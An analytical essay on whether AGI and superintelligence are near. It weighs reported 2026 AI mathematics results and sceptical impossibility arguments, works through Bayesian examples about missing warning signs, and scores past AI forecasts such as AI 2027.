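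Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that independent judges keep changing the criteria for AGI. It cites Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang's announcement in September with ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is fair, though Marcus could have used that definition to reject Huang's claim, at least for any model that still scores zero on long-term memory storage.

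### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In the autumn, AI produced the kind of results that Chen and colleagues had reserved for their highest tier. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. AI then refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for solving a certain basic logic problem has a running time that grows exponentially. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation, and Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November and was also found with AI.

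Clark reports that in the same weeks, a start-up's system proved a long-standing conjecture about quantum computing on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the result. The start-up then ran the system on related problems, and while working on them the system improved its original result twice.

These results refute some common sceptical claims, including the "stochastic parrot" claim that language models only recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. No model's training text contained a proof of these conjectures. The disproved hypothesis is the hardest case to explain away, because much published work assumed it was true, and a system that merely repeated its sources would have repeated that assumption. Even if the models only recombine patterns, recombination is enough to settle questions that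 nobody had been able to answer.

Another claim is that models can't reason deeply. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that the gains from longer reasoning stopped after two to four additional steps. A year later, that is plainly wrong, at least in mathematics. Training on human writing also doesn't limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote it.

It is harder to judge ARC Prize's older claim, in *ARC-AGI*, that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". AI systems can now make discoveries too, but the conjectures were all precise questions that people had posed years or decades earlier, and a computer could check the answers. Deciding which question deserves a decade of work is a different skill, and ARC Prize is still looking for a way to test open-ended innovation.

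The theorems also don't answer the objection about memory. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its score. Such a proof would be a striking example of narrow superhuman ability in an otherwise fairly broad system. It would show that AI need not stop near human level once it is good at something, which would make the remaining gaps more consequential than if every skill levelled off there.

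Clark sees the quantum proof as a taste of the early singularity, which he defines as a time when science advances faster than people can understand it. So far, people have kept up with these results. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler versions of the Exponential Time refutation within days.

### What researchers and sceptics expect

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling, though people still cite the figure as evidence that experts don't believe in AGI. Someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI within ten years could have given the same answer. If the majority was right, AGI depends on something developers have not yet added, and adding it could cause a sudden gain. The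 survey is older than every result in this section except GPT-4's.

A stronger claim is that there is "no credible near-term path to superintelligence". For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Among the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, they found ten chains of reasoning, from ten speakers, that relied on this claim. The quoted phrase is the researchers' label for what the ten had in common. Some of the arguments may be years old, since the episodes run from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers don't assess whether the arguments are sound.

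The best evidence that current systems are not yet close to general human ability is the gaps that remain in 2026, above all in lasting memory and work without a checkable answer. Other evidence has become less convincing. El Louadi, for instance, pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. There is also now at least one possible path to general human ability, in which AI automates AI research and the automated researchers solve continual learning. Whether that path is credible depends on how strongly AI progress would speed up further AI research, which is disputed.

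*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, argues that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects people can manage as they did with earlier ones. It argues that this will hold "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

Better tests of current systems may not bring the two sides much closer. Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk to find the disagreements at the root of each pair. Claims about the present made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. About two thirds of the root disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, broadly agree about what AI can do today but disagree about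 whether the next abilities will come slowly enough for people to adjust.

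## Why superintelligence is hard to rule out, and what an absence of signs proves

Some sceptics say that machines can never reach human-level intelligence, or that building one that does would take more computation than anyone will ever have. Proving either claim would also rule out superintelligence, so nobody would need to look for signs of it.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

The most ambitious recent attempt is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample error-free examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

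The standard for success is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of things a person might do in situation s. A program that picks at random acts like a human with probability |B_s| / |B|. Ingenia only has to find a program A, below some maximum length, that does slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

The margin ε can shrink as situations get more complex, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast.

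The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of examples with yes-or-no labels, with a guarantee that either a short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Deciding which is true is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

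If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones. Whether the program beat guessing would show whether the labels were predictable. The method would then solve the hard problem efficiently, so it can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They accept that the mind may be a form of computation, so their claim is about what people can build in practice.

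The proof's mistake is to require a learning method that works on any source of examples a computer can efficiently generate, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every such source, but it doesn't show that human behaviour can't be learned efficiently.

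Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", yet neural networks learned to label those photographs over a decade ago. The same reasoning would also imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for methods whose built-in assumptions suit it. One idea is to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose rule nobody can work out from the inputs and outputs. But people usually do such calculations with pen and paper, and a model given the intermediate steps can learn them much more easily. Guerzhoy claims that this proof fails and that others like it face the same obstacles, but he doesn't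 claim to have proved that AGI is possible.

The weaker claim that no learner, including a person, is general in an absolute sense does hold. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains that all learning methods have the same expected error when averaged over every possible task, so a method can do well on some tasks only by doing badly on others. But AGI as usually defined only has to cover the tasks that people can do, and superintelligence doesn't have to imitate people, just as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games.

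### Processes that no model captures

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that AGI is mathematically impossible because human minds and their surroundings are "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, watching one case for long enough reveals the average over all cases. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth has grown about 130-fold, while the typical player has about 0.5% of the original stake left.

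Machine learning relies on the assumption that new situations will resemble those in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say this assumption always fails for human life, because people and societies keep changing in ways that past data don't capture. They argue that no amount of computing power would help, because we lack an adequate mathematical model.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument also has to assume that a machine must model such a process more or less completely to act intelligently within it. People evidently act intelligently without doing so. By Landgrebe and Smith's own account, the human brain is purely physical and responds well to unfamiliar events without preparation. They also accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems, and they never show that a partial model can't be good enough to match a person. Without that assumption, their argument supports only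 a warning that good results on old data don't guarantee good results in new conditions.

To their credit, they describe a test in advance. They expect machines to fail on constantly renewed tests because they can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Their paper is dated 9 October 2026, and within weeks AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis with an argument that was in no training data. Taken literally, the prediction has failed. They could reply that mathematics is one of the orderly systems they exempt. A fair test would then need a messier setting, such as a long negotiation.

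### Gödel's theorem and unavoidable errors

An older argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that these statements are true, and that human minds can therefore do something no computer can.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) summarizes the main reply, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Gödel's method shows that if a system is consistent, then a certain statement is true. A computer can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, a person would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about anything as complicated as a human mind. The theorem therefore limits people as well as machines.

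Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result about AI. Suppose an AI system, A, checks whether programs eventually stop, and may decline to answer but is never wrong. Someone then writes a program that uses A to check whether the program itself stops. If A answers that it does, the program runs forever. Otherwise, the program stops at once.

A can't output "stops" for this program, because doing so would make the answer wrong. So A outputs something else, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is never wrong can therefore prove that the program stops, even though A can't give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, where "trusted" means that people assume it is accurate and "human-level" means that it can solve every case that a person can provably solve. They prove a similar limit for systems that answer with probabilities.

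This is a real theorem, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. It doesn't apply to a system that is occasionally wrong, as every human expert is, or to one that nobody assumes to be infallible. Also, under this definition a system that fails one contrived puzzle isn't human-level, whereas a superintelligence only has to be far better than people at nearly all tasks.

The same is true of other proofs that errors are unavoidable. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Panigrahy and Sharan also cite a result that hallucinations are inevitable in one formal model. Such proofs rule out a perfect system but don't establish how often an imperfect one fails, so they are consistent with a system that makes one mistake in a billion answers.

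### What the brain proves

The usual argument for the possibility of AGI is that general intelligence already exists in a physical object, the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. If the laws of physics allow a brain, they presumably allow other things that do the same work. The philosopher Dan Williams says in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that a "responsible" sceptic must at least not assume that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could reproduce.

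Landgrebe and Smith attack a more technical version of the argument, which has three steps: the brain is a finite physical system, physical laws govern how it changes, and a universal quantum computer could simulate any such system as precisely as one likes. They object that the third step is a conjecture and that nobody could write down the equations and starting state for the roughly 10^26 interacting particles in a brain, let alone for its surroundings.

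Copying a brain particle by particle would be a hopeless way to build an AI, but AGI only requires a machine that can do what a brain does. Brains evolved without anyone writing down equations, and engineers built aircraft without simulating a bird. The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't show that people can find another way to build it, or that digital computers are the right material.

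The brain is also an example of only human-level intelligence, so it can't establish that anything far above that level is possible. That requires a reason to think people are not close to the maximum. Scott Alexander offers a simple one in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, though his conclusion doesn't quite follow. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point this intelligence will exceed that of humans. But if each new model closed half the remaining distance to a ceiling just below human level, every model would be better than the last without ever matching a person.

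A ceiling at human level would be a strange coincidence. Machines passed the best humans at chess and Go without slowing down at that level, and recent proofs suggest that the same is happening in mathematics. Digital systems can also run faster than brains, and companies can copy them. Even if no single AI ever reasoned better than the best human expert, thousands of fast copies could outperform any one person at work that can be split up, though perhaps not at work that depends on a single insight.

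The psychologist Steven Pinker, to whom Alexander was replying, objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity you can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This is a good argument against omniscience, which few serious proponents expect. Genewein and colleagues also say that superintelligence would not be all-powerful and might fail to cure ageing or restore the climate. But a system that has to wait for experimental results could still be far better than people at nearly everything.

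### What "no sign" is worth

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) states that the future existence of superintelligence can be neither conclusively proven nor disproven, so people have to rely on assumptions and inferences. They can therefore only estimate its probability, and Bayes' rule shows how much a missing sign should change that estimate. The rule multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by the chance of the observation if that possibility is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

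Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving soon by a sudden route, a 15% chance of arriving soon by a gradual one, and an 80% chance of neither. All numbers here are invented for illustration. They then choose a sign to look for, such as a growing speed-up in research at several AI companies.

| Possibility | Initial probability | Chance of seeing no sign | After no sign | After a sign |
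|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, by a sudden route | 5% | 0.9 | 5% | 3% |
| Soon, by a gradual route | 15% | 0.2 | 4% | 73% |
| Neither | 80% | 0.95 | 91% | 24% |

If no sign appears, the three products are 0.045, 0.03 and 0.76, which add up to 0.835. Dividing each by that total gives the "after no sign" column. The gradual route loses about three quarters of its probability, because it would probably have produced a sign by now. The sudden route rises slightly, from 5% to 5.4%, because the absence of a sign was almost as likely under it as under "neither".

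An absence of signs is good evidence against a gradual arrival of superintelligence but almost none against a sudden one. It lowers the total chance of superintelligence arriving soon from 20% to 9%, and a sudden arrival now accounts for most of that 9%. A sudden arrival is still unlikely, because its own chance has stayed at 5%.

The result depends mostly on the 0.9 chance of seeing no sign, which is too high for some sudden routes. Anyone who expects a leap because AI will take over AI research should expect to see agents doing more and more of that research first. If the chance of no sign is 0.4 instead, the probability of the sudden route falls from 5% to about 2.5%. A figure as high as 0.9 is reasonable for a leap that comes from an unexpected discovery or happens inside a company that publishes little.

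Signs can be weak evidence too. Suppose the chosen sign would appear 30% of the time, instead of 5%, even if superintelligence were not coming soon. Seeing it would then raise the probability of the gradual route to only 33%, and "neither" would still be the most likely at 66%. The acceleration at Anthropic may be a sign of this sort, since a company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, even if superintelligence is not near.

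Time passing without superintelligence does count against a sudden arrival, as long as "soon" means by a specific date. If each route's chance of leading to superintelligence were spread evenly over the next ten years, five years without it would cut the sudden route's chance from 5% to slightly under 3% for the remaining five.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky made the best-known argument against waiting for a clear signal in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts with an experiment in which students sat in a room that filled with smoke. Students who were alone acted 75% of the time, but those in groups held back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that leaving won't embarrass them. It does so even though it is rather poor evidence of a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is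 better evidence, according to a passage quoted in *What's a fire alarm for?*.

Yudkowsky thinks no event will serve as an alarm for AGI. He says important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. He concludes that people can either act without an alarm or wait until it is too late to help much (reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *October 2017 Newsletter*).

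The record since then partly supports him. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people once proposed as signals of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has achieved them without any general agreement that AGI was near. The explainer's own example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, also without producing such agreement.

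But something like an alarm did go off in 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the frenzied debate that followed and points out that nothing he said was new. That fits Yudkowsky's account of how alarms work, since the resignation added little evidence of the danger but made it easier to talk about. It fits less well with his prediction that no alarm would sound, although people were still far from agreeing that the danger was real.

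The essay claims that there may be plenty of evidence beforehand and that people may still disagree about what it means. It doesn't claim that there will be no evidence, so the 0.9 in the example needs separate support from an argument about how a sudden gain would happen.

Yudkowsky's historical claim also leaves out technologies that didn't arrive by surprise, which are less memorable than those that did. In an online discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one commenter objected that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive. To judge how reliable "it seems decades away" is, one would also have to count the technologies that seemed decades away and were.

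### Claims that resist refutation

A theory is hard to test if it predicts that nothing unusual will happen until the very end. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares. They expected the pair's book to be full of evidence and found that it was not. All three work on AI and say critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

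The complaint is fair, but it applies to both sides. Until superintelligence arrives, we should expect much the same ordinary progress whether it will come suddenly or not at all, so observing that progress can't refute either view. In the example, a sign lowers the probability of the sudden route from 5% to 3%, because no sign was expected on that route. Anyone who says that superintelligence will come without warning therefore can't also count each impressive new model as a warning.

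Some sceptical claims are just as hard to disprove. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If we take every success to mean only that the test was too easy, no result could count against their theorem.

### Who has to provide the evidence

Williams gives the standard argument for putting the burden of proof on proponents. They predict that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen within a few years. Events that extreme are rare, so predicting one requires unusually strong evidence.

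In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a low initial probability. *The basic argument for AI safety* presents two opposing views of what that probability should be for superintelligence. One is that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of it within five years. The other is that the chance in any given decade is far below 1% unless there is evidence to raise it.

Suppose a strong sceptic gives the sudden route a 0.1% probability, the gradual one 0.5% and neither 99.4%. After the sign in the first example, the sceptic's total probability of superintelligence soon rises to about 8%, while the person who started at 20% is at 76%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. A second sign that was equally strong and independent of the first would raise the sceptic's probability to about 56%. "Extraordinary evidence" can therefore be a few good signs that don't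 share a common cause, and even a very sceptical person should be able to say how many would be enough.

Another reply is that the claim is not extraordinary. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that people imagine one particular disaster, find it improbable and forget how many other ways AI could do harm. This reasonably defends the claim that AI could be harmful, but superintelligence within a few years is a much more specific claim and needs more support.

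In January 2026, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* criticized short AGI forecasts for resting on stories and improvised models. That criticism has become less true, because by November there were internal company records, outside studies and measured success rates on real research tasks, though people still disagree about what they imply. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* asserts that no realistic understanding of the technology supports a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence. Given the 2026 data, a sceptic needs to explain which step in the feedback loop fails.

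Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the Manhattan Project as a model. In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. The article adds that how bad an outcome would be is little evidence of how likely it is, which is worth remembering when one of the outcomes is extinction.

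However, the example doesn't put the whole burden of proof on those who raise the alarm. Nobody had shown that the air would burn, but the physicists still did the calculation before the test went ahead. The closest equivalent for AI is the feedback equation, but its answer is less clear than Bethe's because estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold for a runaway loop.

Williams is a sceptic, but he knows of no decisive argument for his side, so sceptics have to allow that the proponents may be right. He says the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction.

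### Observations to name in advance

Both sides could make their claims easier to test by saying now what would change their minds. Genewein and colleagues recommend keeping quantitative track of how much AI research AI systems do, which they call a relatively modest measure with possibly outsized benefits. Some tests would look like this:

| Claim | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
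| Automated research will set off a runaway gain | AI does nearly all the research at a company for a year or two, and progress speeds up once but not again |
| One missing ingredient, such as lasting memory, is holding AI back | Developers supply it, and abilities that should depend on it improve no faster than before |
| Machines can't handle situations unlike their training data | An AI does a job with constantly changing demands as well as experienced people do, for months |
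| General human ability is still far off | Agents finish most month-long projects without help, including ones with no checkable answer |

Each test needs a date and a threshold before the results come in, or people will adjust the claim to fit them.

Even then, one outcome can't refute a small probability. If someone gives sudden superintelligence a 5% chance within ten years and it doesn't happen, their estimate may still have been reasonable. But if they make a hundred independent forecasts at 5% and none comes true, they were almost certainly overestimating, because the chance of that happening with accurate forecasts is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

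## How forecasts on both sides have fared

Hardly anyone has made a hundred forecasts about AI that other people can score. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, has one of the longer public records. It made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The 48% hit rate means little on its own, because safe predictions come true more often than bold ones. The evidence in the dispute over superintelligence is mostly weaker, because each side relies on a few famous predictions that the other got wrong.

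### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted how well AI would do on several benchmarks in June 2022. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best model reached 50.3%. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters did. The forecasters were too optimistic about only one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately altered pictures.

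A 2022 forecasting tournament produced a similar miss. Williams notes that superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting other events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so the miss could have been bad luck. The MATH result makes bad luck less likely, though the two misses aren't independent, since both come from underestimating how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

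People continued to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) wrote in early July that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected had not yet come. Within five months, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which is clearly true of mathematics.

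### Forecasts that were too high

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Other companies missed their target dates too, and General Motors gave up on its driverless taxi business, Cruise. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, as the optimists thought possible, but the technology has taken years longer to spread than they predicted.

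In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September it wasn't. The closest result since then came from Anthropic itself, which reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its new code. By that measure Amodei was at least nine months too early, even about the company that builds the tool and has a strong incentive to use it. Anthropic's figure doesn't show how much code AI writes at ordinary companies.

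Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from June 2026, leaves that forecast open but finds AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. He had also expected openly available models to fade, but the best of them were only three to six months behind the leading companies' models.

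### AI 2027 against events

The most detailed forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had some credibility as a forecaster. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he anticipated step-by-step reasoning, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though he also got many things wrong.

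In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes during 2027 from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought it plausible that this would happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take between ten weeks and five years. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later because the distribution had a long tail. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-authors' were later. Critics who treat any date after 2027 as a retreat from the forecast overlook this, although the title makes that an easy mistake.

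For late 2026 the scenario predicted that:

- the stock market would have risen 30% over the year
- the job market for junior programmers would be in turmoil
- 10,000 people would protest against AI in Washington
- OpenBrain would earn $35 billion in the year.

Some of these predictions can't be scored until the year is over. The revenue figure already looks too low, since Wiblin reports that Anthropic's sales in May were running at $47 billion a year. In the scenario, the agents of early 2026 are also bad at video games they have never played. That fits the scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, but not the near-perfect scores in the autumn.

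*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the speed in the project's AI 2027 scenario. In August the project raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the world had taken sixteen months from the scenario's publication to reach the point the scenario reached in twelve, in April 2026. The project also recorded clear misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by the middle of the year, but China had not done so. The project says its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which did not rise in the survey the project had chosen to measure it.

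### Five months ahead, or a hundredfold too high

In November, two people used data from inside AI companies to check different predictions in the scenario, and reached seemingly opposite verdicts. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*). Naam concluded from OpenAI's and Google's figures that the scenario had overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100.

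Lifland looked at research speed. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. By January 2027, the older model doubles their pace and the newest one triples it. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, and computing power for the rest. METR's figures imply that by October 2026 AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the whole gain came from algorithms, they were improving 2.4 times as fast, because half of 1 (computing power) plus half of 2.4 (algorithms) is 1.7. The scenario reaches that level around January 2027, so this rough method also puts real progress a few months ahead of the scenario.

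But Lifland's five-month figure depends on the middle of a very wide range, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3 times. The same calculation would then give about 1.5 times for algorithms, which is the scenario's figure for early 2026, and reality would be more than half a year behind the scenario.

Naam was looking at task length. The scenario's authors had published a chart in which AI could by now complete software tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's. OpenAI's agents manage 16 minutes. Much of that gap comes from comparing a benchmark forecast with ordinary work, and Naam acknowledges that the chart's creators had warned of this difference. Still, the chart was too high even for benchmarks. A working month is about 167 hours, and the estimated benchmark horizon is nine hours. Closing that gap would take just over four doublings, or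 about 17 months at one doubling every four months.

Research sped up about as much as predicted, but AI did not take on the long independent tasks that were expected to accompany the speed-up. AI still mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, so it can speed up their work even if it can only do short tasks alone. The speed-up is therefore poor evidence that AI will soon be able to do the research without them.

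### Why timelines lengthened in late 2025

People's estimates of when AI will reach some milestone, known as "timelines", moved a long way in both directions within about a year. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. GPT-5 had been exactly on trend, but the public saw it as a flop. Reasoning models seemed to generalise less than people had hoped, and agents were too unreliable for most work. According to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said many people had pushed their dates back after realising how uneven AI's performance was.

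Wiblin argued in January 2026 that more than half of the previous year's gains in AI capability might have come from letting models use more computing power per answer. If that continued, AI would eventually cost more than the people it replaced.

The AI Futures Project also moved its dates back. Its main milestone is now the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 (2026) gives the typical dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The group says much of the delay came from lowering its estimate of how much AI would speed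 up research before coding was fully automated.

### Why they shortened in 2026

Opinion had begun to turn by the time the new model came out. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025, and over the next month many programmers found that it could work on large projects unsupervised. Karpathy now described agents as a powerful "alien tool". Wiblin points out that nobody had made visible progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning. He attributes the change to errors per step becoming rare enough that handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. This is the threshold effect we would expect if reliability compounds across steps.

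As the year went on, revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected, and Anthropic reported large gains from using its own models. Redwood Research found that AI still cost about 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks as the tasks got longer, so Wiblin largely withdrew his argument about cost.

The main evidence on the other side was AI's poor performance on work without clear instructions. In a simulated vending-machine business, models ended up with about $10,000, while a good human player could probably have made over $60,000. An AI running a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On short, well-defined professional tasks, however, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time,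 though the graders were AI models. After weighing all this evidence in July, Wiblin moved his predicted date for AGI about one year earlier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about the same rate when people were pessimistic about AI progress as when they were excited about it. Much of the swing in opinion therefore came from how people interpreted the trend rather than from changes in the trend.

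| Forecast made | Milestone | AI Futures Project's date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI | 2027 likeliest; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 (typical date in the model) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

In April Lifland expected AI to be able to take over the coding in AI research in 2030. By November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research as a whole, in 2027. The second milestone is harder, so this last change in his forecast is larger than the three-year difference suggests.

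The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how sensitive such dates are to judgement. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how quickly time horizons double from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model's 80% horizon was about one hour in February. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, his old assumptions require 12.6 doublings, which would take until late 2031, while his new ones require 11 and would take until late 2029. His actual model lets progress speed up, so its dates are earlier.

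In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo assumed that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponded to a 20-fold speed. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Methods based on time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

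METR's report on Anthropic then caused the biggest revision. In December the group had lengthened its timelines, partly because it expected less of a speed-up before full automation. Eleven months later it shortened them because METR had apparently found such a speed-up. Kokotajlo had given a speed-up like the one observed a probability of about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions are in the right direction but late, since the companies had been reporting much the same thing for months. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility.

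### Forecasts as they stand

| Source | Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
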